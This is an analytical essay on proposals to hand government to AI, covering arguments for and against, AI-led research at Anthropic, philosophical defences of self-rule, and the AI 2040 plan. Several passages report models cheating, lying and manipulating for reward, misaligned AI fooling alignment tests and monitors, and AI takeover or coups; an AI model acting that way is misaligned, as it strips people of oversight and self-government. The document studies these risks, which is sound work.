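Alexander starts from the harm done by bad government. If better leaders would have prevented deaths, poverty and crime, then refusing a much better leader because it is a machine also harms people. People who agree on what an AI government would achieve can still disagree, on principle, about whether good government could make up for the loss of self-rule.

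His argument for stability is more distinctive. He says the defenders of freedom have to win every time, because a would-be dictator with an AI army has to win only once. An incorruptible guardian could end that danger. The same reasoning applies to hostile AI, which might act too fast for human officials to stop it.

This argument depends on how large the yearly risk is without a guardian, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that without a guardian there is a 1% chance each year of a permanent dictatorship or an AI takeover, and that any guardian installed today would have a 10% chance of being bad itself. The cumulative risk without a guardian would pass 10% by the eleventh year, so anybody who cares about the next century should apparently install one. If the yearly risk were only 0.1%, the cumulative risk would take more than a century to reach 10%.

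But people could wait. If a year of research reduced the chance of a bad guardian from 10% to 8%, waiting would be worth the extra 1% risk from the delay, and it would stay worthwhile as long as research reduced the danger faster than delay added to it. The argument for stability therefore supports a handover at some point more strongly than a handover soon.

Other people, such as the man Teslo quotes, support handover mainly because they see nothing better. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon says, in a comment quoted by thezvi, that for decades the best predictor of an organisation's success has been its willingness to give more of itself to AI. If so, organisations that refuse may lose their influence to others. According to thezvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander's first choice is still a global pause in AI development, but he thinks it probably won't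 happen. Some support for handover may therefore be weaker than it sounds, because a person can prefer it to extinction or dictatorship without thinking it good.

### Objections to doing it in practice

Every version depends on knowing the AI's actual goals. In his November 2026 lectures, Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly, as Carlsmith feared, and Christiano doesn't think any available fix is reliable yet. Developers now watch for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. At DealBook, Brockman warned that this may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, according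 to Business Today.

A test would have to be very good to justify a handover. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned. If a test catches nine out of ten misaligned systems and never fails an aligned one, passing it reduces that chance to about 2%. If a misaligned AI is clever enough to fool the test half the time, passing reduces the chance only to about 11%. Handover is attractive only if the AI is more capable than human leaders, but such an AI is also the most likely to fool a test written by humans.

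Supporters could reply that nobody can read a president's mind either, but voters can remove a president they have misjudged, whereas a handover might be irreversible. If a simple majority in Congress could dismiss the AI guardian of democracy, a would-be tyrant would need only that majority to get rid of it, which is a reason to make the handover irreversible. But then people would be stuck with any mistake they had made in building the AI. A very high threshold for dismissal, such as the two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states that the American constitution requires for an amendment, would be a compromise, but it would help only if people could still run the country after voting to take it back.

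Teslo also asks at what point most of humanity would have consented. Obsolete extends this objection to Amodei. It argues that a truly democratic process would begin by asking whether to build AI that can replace people, and that Amodei has already made this decision and offers the public, at most, some influence over the details. For example, about 1,000 Americans once helped revise the document that describes how Claude should behave, but Anthropic alone decides whether to ask people and what to do with their answers.

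Alexander's AI president would partly meet this objection, because Americans would have to amend their constitution and then elect it. An American vote could not authorise the AI god, because Americans have no right to choose a ruler for everyone else.

Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* objects to the terms of the whole debate. It argues that asking whether machine gods will be good or evil discards the information people need to deal with AI as it is now. This is a fair criticism of the "God" version, which depends on a machine that nobody has built. It is less convincing against the Kemalist version, since armies already use AI and somebody has to decide whom their future systems will obey.

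### How many people support handover?

According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies, and a larger share of people in core roles inside them, accept some version of handover. Ball told Axios that it is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", although he added that people who hold it don't always think a handover is good. Both claims are impressions from well-placed people rather than poll results, and they may combine people who want a handover with people who only expect one.

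Obsolete claims that nobody voted for machines that replace people and that nobody would if they had the chance. The second claim is a guess about public opinion, since no such vote has taken place. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible Democratic candidate for president in 2028, seems to think that opposing handover will be popular. He has argued from the Book of Genesis that God gave dominion over the Earth to humans.

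A poll that asked only about "handing control to AI" would be hard to interpret. Perhaps many people would accept AI soldiers that cannot join a coup, but hardly anyone would accept a machine that arranges the world as it sees fit.

### Do the opponents have a plan?

Mowshowitz opposes handover, but he thinks most other opponents have no alternative to offer. In thezvi he calls their position "The Plan is No Plan". He says company leaders know that people don't want a handover, so they talk about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps with the help of wiser AI, will work out the rest. He thinks every alternative people have suggested, except not building superintelligent AI, either involves something worse or would soon collapse.

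Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, has tried to describe how humans could keep control by using AI to monitor AI. The aligned systems would have to stay more capable than the misaligned ones and use that advantage to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak says this won't happen on the present path, where humans would quickly lose control. To keep it, they would have to improve alignment and monitoring faster and limit the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz, who admires Barak's essay, says Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce such a limit.

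Barak gives his proposal substance by identifying what would have to improve and admitting that it hasn't. The proposal resembles the Kemalist version more than it may seem to, because in both, aligned AI protects people from threats they could not handle alone. But Barak wants humans to keep directing that AI, whereas Alexander thinks that any human who directs it is a danger.

Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, denies that the silent consensus exists and disavows it. Leike's statement doesn't explain how people would stay in control, but it is public and comes from a named researcher. Axios had no such statement to support its description of opinion inside Anthropic.

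Parekh expects billions of AI systems to work for eight billion people, with no single ruler and no pause. This would avoid putting one machine in charge, but it doesn't answer the argument that competition makes people lose influence even when every system works for somebody.

Altman comes closest to Mowshowitz's own answer. According to The Tribune, he told the United Nations Security Council in September that developers should not train AI systems unless they can make a strong case that the systems will stay under human control. But the leading companies have continued to release more advanced models, and the rule would mean much more if they said in advance what evidence would make them stop training and let someone else judge it. Until they do, Mowshowitz's charge seems mostly fair.

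### AI research as an early test

AI companies may hand over a good deal of authority by letting AI build the next AI, long before any country votes on an AI president. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic uses "led" for work that Claude leads under human supervision, a level it labels AL4, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude ran a quarter of the research on its own. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Even a large error, though, would leave a steep rise in six months.

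Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to The Straits Times. But an AI can write nearly all the code for an experiment that a person designed, so the share that Claude leads is a better guide to how much authority it has. That share still doesn't show how often people disagree with Claude or what happens when they do.

Whoever runs AI research decides which experiments to run, whether a worrying result is a real problem or a fault in the test, and when a new model is safe enough to use. An AI that made these decisions would influence the values of its successors, including any that later advised ministers or controlled weapons. Small faults could also build up. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on good values intact, their chance of surviving fifty generations would be only about 60%.

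Supervision could become nominal without anyone abolishing it. Suppose 200 researchers can each properly review five experiments a day, or 1,000 in total. They can check most of the experiments if Claude runs 1,200 a day, but only 2% if it runs 50,000, and they will then probably rely on AI to choose which ones.

Anthropic recognises part of this danger. Amodei wrote in his November reply that the company doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision or understanding. He also wants caution about using AI for alignment research, because people may not be able to trust its work. But The Straits Times points out that he didn't say where the limit should be. The company also told investors in its stock-market filing that each new version of Claude directly speeds up work on the next. Having promoted this speed to investors,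 Anthropic will find it hard to slow down enough for its staff to understand every step.

Wang has described one way to relieve the pressure. According to TheWrap, he says Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called on every AI company, including Meta, to use the vast majority of its computing power to serve customers rather than to make AI improve itself. The proposal's advantage is that compliance could be measured, though it would also suit a company behind in AI research.

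According to thezvi, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wants governments to promptly get reports on how much of the process of building AI companies have automated. This request is modest and would be useful whether or not one supports handover. The reports would be most informative if they included how often staff reject an AI's proposals, how long they spend on each one, and whether the company could continue its research if it had to switch the AI off.

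### The four questions

Under Kemalist AI, humans would still pass laws and set budgets. The AI would decide only whether somebody was trying to seize power, but that decision could override all the others. An AI president would make the decisions presidents make now, and AI representatives in the Parliament of Angels would vote on laws. The AI god would decide everything that binds society.

Courts and legislators could overrule an AI president, and citizens could overrule their own representatives, but nobody could overrule the god. The Kemalist guardian is also meant to resist some human orders, because a guardian that obeyed every order could not protect against a coup.

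People could take power back from an AI president at the next election if the election was fair and they hadn't become dependent on the AI. Taking power back from an AI that served as an armed guardian or a god would probably require its agreement. Authority over AI research is still fairly easy to recover. Anthropic could put people back in charge of the work that Claude leads, though progress would be slower. This will become harder if Anthropic's researchers stop understanding the models they supervise.

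Citizens would share power equally under the Parliament of Angels and have none under the AI god. For now, a few companies decide how much of AI research to automate, and their choice may affect whether any of these arrangements ever becomes possible.

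## Whether self-rule matters if people are ruled well

Suppose one of those permanent handovers works. An AI system has governed the world for fifty years. Nobody is poor, crime is rare and wars have stopped. People choose their own work, friends and religion, and they can say what they like about the government. The AI makes the laws, sets the taxes and decides what humanity does with its spare wealth. It is spending that wealth on settling space rather than on extending lives from 100 years to 150. No human has a say in these decisions, and nobody can overrule or remove the AI.

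This report's fourth premise is that losing human control would be a grave loss even if nobody died. This AI government is a hard test of that premise because people seem to have lost only control.

### Protection against a ruler that goes wrong

The most familiar argument for self-rule is that rulers make mistakes and change, so people need a way to remove them. Fifty years of good government by an AI would be strong evidence in its favour, but an update, an attack or an unfamiliar situation could still change how it governs.

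Invented numbers can illustrate why the power to remove a government matters. Suppose an elected government stays good for twenty years on average before it turns bad, and voters then take four years to replace it. People would live under bad government a sixth of the time. Now suppose an AI government has only a 0.1% chance of turning bad each year, but stays bad forever once it does. It is much safer for the first century, and the chance that it has turned bad by the end of that century is still less than 10%. The chance rises to one in six after about 180 years and 63% after a thousand. If people could remove the AI within four years of its turning bad, they would live under bad government only about 0.4% of the time.

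This argument fails if the AI is perfectly reliable, since people would never need to remove it. But they would have to decide whether to give up the power to remove it before they could know it was that reliable. The argument is also not an objection to AI rule that people can end, which does best in the example.

### Keeping options open

A reliable ruler can also have the wrong values. If somebody in 1800 had built a machine that perfectly enforced the moral views of most governments of the time, it would have preserved slavery and kept women from voting. People today are presumably wrong about some things too, without knowing which.

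A good AI wouldn't have to preserve the opinions people held when it took power. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Such an AI might have ended slavery sooner than humans did. But it could only follow people's improved wishes if they agreed. Well-informed people could disagree forever about whether to settle space or live longer, and an AI that chose for them would close an option they had good reason to keep.

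People's contentment doesn't show that the AI chose well. Bales cites the political theorist Steven Lukes's idea of a kind of power that works by changing what people believe and want. After fifty years, everyone might support the space programme because the AI persuaded them to.

So the argument from uncertain values holds where the answer to a question is partly up to the people who must live with it, but not where the question has a right answer and the AI reliably finds it. Like the argument from error, it is an objection only to rule that people cannot revoke.

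### The kindly master

Pettit's idea of non-domination gives a reason to object to a ruler's power even if nothing goes wrong. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary when its holder doesn't have to take account of the interests of the people it affects. A slave whose master never gives an order is better off than other slaves but is still dominated, because the master could interfere at any time.

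*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies this idea to superintelligence. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that, if people are lucky, the machines might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He argues that a benevolent AI would still be people's master, because it could harm them if it wanted to.

A human master may wake up in a bad mood, or die and leave his slaves to a crueller son. A reliably good AI would never want to harm people, so its power to do so might seem purely theoretical. A follower of Pettit can reply that people's safety would then depend entirely on the AI's character, not on anything they could do themselves. That is true, but it is less clear whether this makes them unfree or only dependent.

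The philosopher Thomas Simpson raised a different difficulty in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Any large enough group of citizens could band together and oppress the rest, so if the mere ability to interfere makes others unfree, nobody has ever been free. The best reply is probably that such a group would first have to organise and overcome the law, while the AI government could act immediately.

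Bales suggests that AI systems might build institutions to limit one another's power over humans. This would make abuse less likely, much as several kind masters watching one another would be safer than one. But people would still depend on the AI systems to maintain those institutions.

The objection therefore holds even if the AI is reliably good, at least for those who accept Pettit's idea of freedom. The objection applies only to unchecked power, so an AI government that people could control would not dominate them. An annual vote to dismiss it might not be enough control, because Pettit also wants individuals to be able to contest particular decisions. Australian voters could remove their government throughout the Robodebt years, but this did little for a claimant with a false debt.

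### Taking part in decisions

John Stuart Mill discussed a very similar thought experiment in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He rejected the common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best government if people could be sure of a good monarch. He wrote that such a ruler would have to be practically all-seeing to govern well, and the result would be one man of "superhuman mental activity" managing a "mentally passive people". Mill doubted that any man could do the job, but he thought the arrangement would be bad even if one could. He argued that people develop judgement and public spirit by using them, and that they would have little reason to think hard about public questions if their conclusions made no difference.

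Mill also considered a good ruler who allowed free debate, as the AI government does. People would form opinions about how they were governed, and sooner or later most of them would disagree with the ruler. A ruler who gave way would in effect be sharing power with them. Otherwise, they would learn that their debates didn't affect how they were governed.

Supporters of AI rule could answer that people would have plenty of other ways to exercise their minds, such as studying mathematics, raising children or running orchestras. The AI could even leave local matters to town councils. Most citizens of today's democracies do little more in politics than vote every few years, so it is hard to claim that politics keeps their minds active. This answer works fairly well against Mill's claim about mental development, but less well against the claim that deciding things together is worthwhile in itself.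 Amodei grants something like this for ordinary activities in his reply quoted by thezvi, where he says people may prefer to do some things themselves, even if AI does them better, to stay engaged in what matters to them. Governing might be one of those things.

Mill's argument still applies if the AI is reliably good, and it covers cases that the other arguments don't. If people could dismiss the AI every year but were so pleased with it that they never thought about public affairs, they would be neither dominated nor in much danger, but they would be just as passive. By the same reasoning, AI has a proper role in politics when it helps citizens understand a question and reach their own decision.

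### Consent

Another tradition holds that ruling well does not give anyone the right to rule. John Locke argued in 1689 that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. Similarly, a stranger has no right to take charge of a family's money without asking, even if he doubles it and the family may be grateful.

David Hume replied in 1748 that hardly any government began with consent, and that staying in a country doesn't count as agreement. He compared a poor man who cannot afford to leave to someone carried onto a ship asleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's authority by not jumping overboard. This weakens the case against the AI government, because if lack of consent makes it illegitimate, nearly every government in history is illegitimate too. But people in a democracy get some say at each election, even if that is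 less than full consent, whereas people under the AI government never get another chance to decide who governs them.

Suppose that every adult had voted for the AI government when it began. Fifty years later, most people would have been born after the vote or been too young to take part in it. Thomas Jefferson worried about this problem in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead about 19 years later, and concluded that laws should lapse after that long unless the living renewed them. If the same rule applied to an AI government, people would have to be able to remove it.

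If government requires people's consent, that is therefore a reason to oppose permanent AI rule, however good the AI is. People could still consent to an AI government if they really chose it and can refuse to renew it.

### Civilisation as an inheritance

Ball, who attacked the silent consensus in his Harvard lecture, also gave a reason for human primacy that does not depend on ability. Humans built civilisation and worked out its laws, music and morality, and he thinks the living have inherited it and are its stewards. He calls himself a human chauvinist and says that no increase in machine intelligence could cancel this claim. He accepts that AI systems are heirs "in some sense" because they have read almost everything that people have written, but he would still have them join a conversation that belongs to humans.

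The Harvard Salient agrees with Ball's conclusion but finds his reason inadequate. It argues that if human activity matters only because it is human, Ball has no account of what is good about people or what they should do with their freedom. It argues instead for a defence based on the capacity to choose and the virtue to choose well. That basis would be more appealing but also riskier, because an AI might turn out to be more virtuous than its makers.

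Ball's use of the word "steward" also raises a problem, because stewards look after something for others, in this case future generations. If an AI would look after civilisation better, a conscientious steward might seem obliged to step aside. Trust law suggests an answer. Trustees may hire an expert to manage the investments, but they normally cannot hand over the whole trust, because somebody must remain answerable to the beneficiaries. On this reading, Ball's argument allows a great deal of AI administration and rules out only an irrevocable transfer.

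Ball's argument applies even if AI is reliably good, because it is based on the fact that people built civilisation. But a human dictator is also an heir of those people, so the argument supports human primacy without supporting self-government. Ball needs his separate claim about the standing of each citizen to justify self-government.

### Human rule has often been terrible

These arguments would sound strange to many people in history, because human control is not worth much to people who have no share in it. A woman enslaved in Mississippi in 1850, for example, had no share in government, so an AI that freed her and fed her children would not have taken any self-rule from her. Premise 4 is therefore too broad without Bales's distinction between a dictator losing control and a democracy losing it.

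The record of cruelty is still a poor argument for a ruler nobody can remove, because much of the worst cruelty happened under rulers people couldn't remove. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, which he explained by elected governments having to face voters and a free press. Democracies have also treated people without a vote very badly, including slaves and the inhabitants of colonies, which suggests sharing power more widely.

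An outside government that rescues people doesn't have to be permanent. The United Nations governed East Timor from October 1999, after Indonesian-backed militias had devastated it, and handed power to an independent government in May 2002. An AI government might help a cruel dictator's subjects more than removing the dictator alone would, but this would justify only a temporary AI government that prepared people to take over.

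### Does competence give a right to rule?

Plato compared the state to a ship whose crew fight over the helm and ignore the one person who knows how to navigate. Most people accept the authority of experts every day. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate when following its directions helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than they would by working things out alone. A patient who follows a pharmacist's instructions, for example, does better than one who guesses. If the AI government is as good as it is in the thought experiment, it would seem to pass this test on almost everything.

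Raz allowed an exception for matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly. Marriage is the obvious example, since few people would want even a perfect matchmaker to have the power to compel them. A central question in the disagreement is whether collective decisions are like marriage in this respect, or like medicine, where deciding correctly matters more.

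Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that voting is unlike marriage, because a bad marriage mostly harms the people in it, while a vote helps to impose a policy on everyone else. He compares voters to jurors. Just as a defendant shouldn't go to prison because the jurors paid no attention to the evidence, he argues, citizens shouldn't have to live under laws that ignorant voters chose. This seems to me the most serious argument for government by AI, because it appeals to people's rights, as the case for self-rule does.

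David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being right does not give someone authority over others. Even if experts on government exist, reasonable people disagree about who they are, and nobody should have to submit to rulers whose expertise they can reasonably doubt. A long record of success would reduce this doubt on questions such as how to prevent floods. It would reduce it less on whether to pursue longer lives or settle space, because people disagree about what would count as success.

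The history of the competence argument is another reason for caution. Mill himself worked for the East India Company for 35 years and thought despotism legitimate for peoples he considered unready for liberty. Rulers who used this reasoning usually judged their own competence and rarely found their subjects ready. An AI could have a better case than the British did in India, because others could test its competence. But if people came to depend on the AI for those tests, it too would be judging itself.

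Amodei rejects outright the trade of self-determination for efficiency, but it is hard to avoid in smaller matters. According to Obsolete, he said in February that representative governments might one day have a say in the document that guides Claude's values, but not today, because legislatures are so slow. Although deciding how to train a product is different from governing a country, his reason was speed, and each similar exception would slightly weaken the principle.

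### What if AI systems matter morally too?

The arguments so far have ignored the possibility that an AI ruler has interests of its own. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books on moral standing, point out that scientists increasingly take seriously the idea that AI systems might soon be sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. If sentience gives a being moral standing, the interests of AI systems could outweigh those of humans, perhaps individually or perhaps because there are so many of these systems.

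Several arguments for human self-rule would also count against human control of AI systems if those systems were sentient. If unchecked power makes people unfree, humans who can switch off or retrain a sentient AI at will may be dominating it. If everybody subject to a law should have a say in it, AI systems might deserve votes. Humans would have about 7% of the votes if 8 billion humans and 100 billion AI systems had one each. Under Ball's chauvinism, humans would stay in charge anyway, but preferring one's own kind for no further reason has a bad history among humans.

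Nobody knows whether any AI system is or will be sentient, and a system could govern well without feeling anything. Sentience alone wouldn't give an AI a right to rule either. Children, foreign visitors and animals all have moral standing without having a right to vote or govern. These comparisons are weaker if AI systems can deliberate as well as any adult, because excluding such a group forever would resemble caste rule. But the remedy for that exclusion is to share power, with protections for both humans and AI systems, since a permanent AI government that gave humans no say would wrong them in the same way.

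AI systems can also be copied, so if they could vote, a company could create a million new voters in an afternoon, all with the same opinions. Before anyone gave AI systems political rights, they would need to decide what counts as one AI and who may create more of them. Humans have good reason to keep final authority while these questions are open, though that doesn't justify ignoring the interests of AI systems.

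### Those who would welcome successors

A few people think that it would be no loss if humanity lost control to AI or even disappeared. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as humanity's offspring, who would eventually leave to seek their own fortunes while their aged parents faded away. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI and not resist it. He has since argued that succession is inevitable because humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, researchers will work out how intelligence functions and take it beyond the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

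Ginevra Davis's essay *The Silicon Man* (Arena Magazine, March 2026) explores a metaphor Elon Musk has used since 2014, that humans may be a bootloader for superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer, loads the main software and then has nothing left to do. Davis grants that people who remained afterwards would rightly feel marginalised, but she also finds wonder in the process and compares it to the way immigrants who passed through Ellis Island worked for the sake of those who came after. Teslo considers the essay the best account of this outlook and quotes its claim that "man evolved to mine the silicon".

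The view seems to be rare, as Teslo acknowledges, but it's easy to find powerful people expressing weaker, related views. Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism* quotes Musk as saying that in the long term "AI's gonna be in charge". It also cites Altman's 2017 guess that humans would either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and fade into an evolutionary side branch, or find a way to merge with machines. Neither remark is an endorsement, and succession wouldn't be good just because it was inevitable, in the same way that people are right to see doctors even though death is inevitable.

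The comparison with children, the most attractive part of the case, leaves out how children take over. They grow up in a society with their parents, share power with them for decades and have no right to take away their parents' vote. Parents also have some reason to expect that their children will enjoy things the parents would recognise as worthwhile. With AI this is uncertain. Shapira, in *AI Superseding Humanity is a GOOD Thing?!*, put the problem to Lumpenspace, an AI enthusiast who gives a 30% chance of AI superseding humanity and is content with it. Lumpenspace agreed that a universe full of paperclips would have no value. He was sure it wouldn't happen because a superintelligence would find such a goal boring, yet he also said that nobody can predict how a superintelligence thinks, which undermines his certainty. Once he accepts that some successors would be worthless, he needs a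 reason to expect a good one, and that raises the problem of alignment again.

People already alive would still have claims even if their successors were wonderful. A landlord who expects better tenants can't evict the present ones for that reason alone. Successionists can answer that a good enough future outweighs the claims of living people, but eight billion people would then have to give up their place for beings who don't yet exist, and hardly any of those people have agreed to that.

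### Which worries depend on self-rule having value in itself?

Most worries about human sovereignty don't depend on self-rule being valuable in itself. If a misaligned AI seizes power, or a general does so with an army of obedient machines, people lose their protection against whatever the new ruler wants. Someone who values voting only as a safeguard therefore has good reason to object. The same reason applies to gradual disempowerment, even while incomes are rising, because people who have lost their bargaining power will have no defence if the economy stops serving them. It also applies to permanently handing control to an AI whose goals nobody can verify, which currently includes every AI.

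The argument from protection doesn't count against a permanent AI government that people somehow know to be good. An objector has to argue instead that being under unchecked power is bad in itself, that authority needs renewed consent, that humans hold civilisation in trust, or that people ought to shape their common future together. I think these reasons have force, and that people under such a government would have lost something important. The loss seems grave if they would otherwise have had a decent democracy, but not if they would otherwise have had a famine or a police state.

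Nearly all of these objections fail against an AI government if people can challenge its decisions and have real power to dismiss it. The only strong objection left is that citizens would lose some of the value of taking part in government, and many might reasonably accept that loss in return for better hospitals.

The difference matters in practice well before anyone builds such a government. A person who values self-rule only as protection should become more willing to hand over authority as the evidence that AI would rule well gets stronger, and should eventually agree to hand it over permanently. A person who also values self-rule for its own sake could accept the same evidence and use the AI as an adviser, while keeping the right to ignore its advice even when doing so is a mistake.

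## Plans and laws to keep humans in charge: AI 2040 and its rivals

A country that insisted on its right to ignore AI advice could lose ground to rivals that simply followed such advice, so several groups have proposed agreements that would bind the rivals too. The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A". The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, imagined a race to superintelligence that ended in either human extinction or permanent rule by a few people. Plan A is also a story told year by year, but it is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. It assumes that the American government makes good choices, while other countries behave as they realistically might.

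Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who runs the project, told Lawfare that he worries most about losing control of AI systems and next about concentration of power. He ranks world war, unemployment and terrorism lower. The plan therefore mainly aims to prevent takeover by misaligned AI and rule by whoever owns obedient AI. Kokotajlo calls rapid automation of AI research a power grab even if it is safe, because a chief executive with an army of loyal superintelligences might be able to control the government.

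### What the United States and China would agree

In the scenario, companies would build superintelligence by 2030 if nobody intervened. AI is the main issue in the 2028 American presidential election, and the winner makes a deal with China in 2029.

The deal mainly targets AI that does AI research. If each generation of AI quickly designs a better one, the systems could change faster than anybody can check them. The two governments forbid this and put a ceiling on how capable AI may be. They raise the ceiling together, at the same rate, until AI matches the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and then stop raising it. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that existing companies would still train the models and sell their services, and that other countries would join in return for a share of the benefits.

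AI companies would also have to publish their research. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that they should disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a finished model. Conversations with customers would stay private. Publication is supposed to weaken the race, since a company gains little from a new method if its competitors can read about it straight away. It would also let outsiders see what values a company was training into its AI, making it harder for an executive to hide the kind of secret loyalty that Davidson and colleagues fear.

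In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one reader argued that researchers might find a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and that publishing it, as the plan proposes, would spread it around the world. Another reported that Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, had conceded that slowing new methods down must depend mostly on regulation. The case for publication seems stronger as a check on hidden loyalties than as a way to slow dangerous research.

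### How each side would check on the other

Neither government has to trust the other, because AI needs many specialised chips that only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make. Inspectors from both countries would follow new chips from the factory to approved data centres. They would trace existing chips through sales records, and Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of them. Monitoring devices in the data centres would let each side see what the other was doing. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo, these devices might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

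The missing 1.5% could still be a lot of chips. If the world had 20 million, to take an invented number, 300,000 would be unaccounted for. The authors calculate that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat, which is one reason they don't want the pause to last forever. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

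The deal also has to be safe to leave, because computing capacity would keep growing during the slowdown. Kokotajlo thinks that if the deal collapsed, the race might restart with ten or even a hundred times as much. The plan proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the other's new data centres, returning both to roughly where they began.

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
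|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal |
| Early 2030s | They raise the capability ceiling in step |
| About 2035 | They pause at the level of top human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans still have jobs |
| 2037 | Lie detectors for AI become reliable |
| 2038 | Alignment becomes an established science |
| 2040 | Humans hand over final authority, and superintelligence follows |

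AI 2040 puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, though he thinks every alternative is worse. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and the world avoids catastrophe.

### What humans would still control in 2040

Speaking only for himself, Alexander says that once people are very certain that AI is fully aligned, they "hand over the sovereignty layer of government" and keep the "policy layer". An American president or a Chinese leader would still make everyday decisions, but AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse to fire them for somebody attempting a coup. His reason is that humans are the ones likely to break treaties and start wars.

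Plan A therefore delays a handover by about a decade and attaches conditions to it, but does not prevent it. In 2040 humans would pass laws and set budgets, much as they would under the Kemalist AI that Alexander later described. They could not overrule the AI on the use of force, and would presumably have to ask the AI for that power if they wanted it back. Alexander writes that the AI systems would "continue to let humans run the policy layer" because they are aligned. Under Pettit's idea of freedom, people who govern only because an AI lets them are not free.

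In one branch of the plan, humans keep the final say. Rodriguez and Cox explain that if nobody solves alignment, the pause may continue indefinitely. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, also observes that the plan's authors seem careful not to say that the handover would be wise.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who helped to criticise the plan while it was being written, would prefer a slower handover. He argues that two years between a science of alignment and a transfer of authority is too short for most people to understand the change and consent to it. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, says the plan's authors would prefer a slower handover too. A reader therefore can't easily tell which parts of the ending the authors want and which they merely consider realistic. Ngo advised them to remove the later dates, but they put 2040 in the title.

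The plan does least about gradual disempowerment. In the scenario, more than nine in ten Americans have no job by 2036 and live partly on a "citizens' dividend" from the state. Their government no longer needs their work and gets little tax from it, which is what made the comparison with oil states worrying. The plan relies on other protections. Kokotajlo expects many companies to offer similar AI products under disclosure rules, which he compares to ingredient labels on food, so that no company can quietly manipulate an election. The scenario also gives voters and politicians excellent AI forecasters to consult. These protections would help people use the power they have, but they wouldn't give the state a new reason to need its citizens.

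### What the critics say, and how the authors reply

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has detailed rules for monitoring chips but almost none for settling disputes. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, which frightens American regulators but not Chinese ones. The US president telephones Xi Jinping, and they threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban. The critic says that international agreements are supposed to replace such confrontations with a procedure, and that neither country will let its rival cripple its economy without knowing what steps would come before war. Nuclear deterrence at least has radar to detect missiles, while this plan would rely on warnings from a panel of experts who disagree.

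One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, that a better procedure would be welcome, and that even a loose deal with full transparency would be better than the current situation. This is a fair argument that a deal would be better than none, but it doesn't explain why either government would sign one.

China's motives are also uncertain. The scenario assumes that China agrees to a deal because it is falling behind. The critic thinks China may never feel that threatened, because it leads in batteries, robots and electricity and its AI is perhaps eight months behind America's. The author replied that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up.

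For anyone worried about self-government, the most serious criticism concerns surveillance. Governments would have physical access to the data centres that run nearly all AI, and in the scenario nearly everything people do involves AI. The plan promises that some services will keep no record of what users type. But the same critic notes that services with the firmest version of this promise are capped at 100,000 high-end chips, while services without it are capped at 100 billion, a million times as many. The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepts that the authors mean to avoid authoritarianism but still calls their proposals "profoundly authoritarian".

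The author responded that the plan would still work with much more private computing and without its ban on new advanced models that anyone can download. The plan would be better if it included this concession. But the concession doesn't resolve another reader's objection that any group of governments strong enough to carry out Plan A could also carry it out without the privacy rules. The inspectors who prevent a takeover would have some of the tools needed for a coup.

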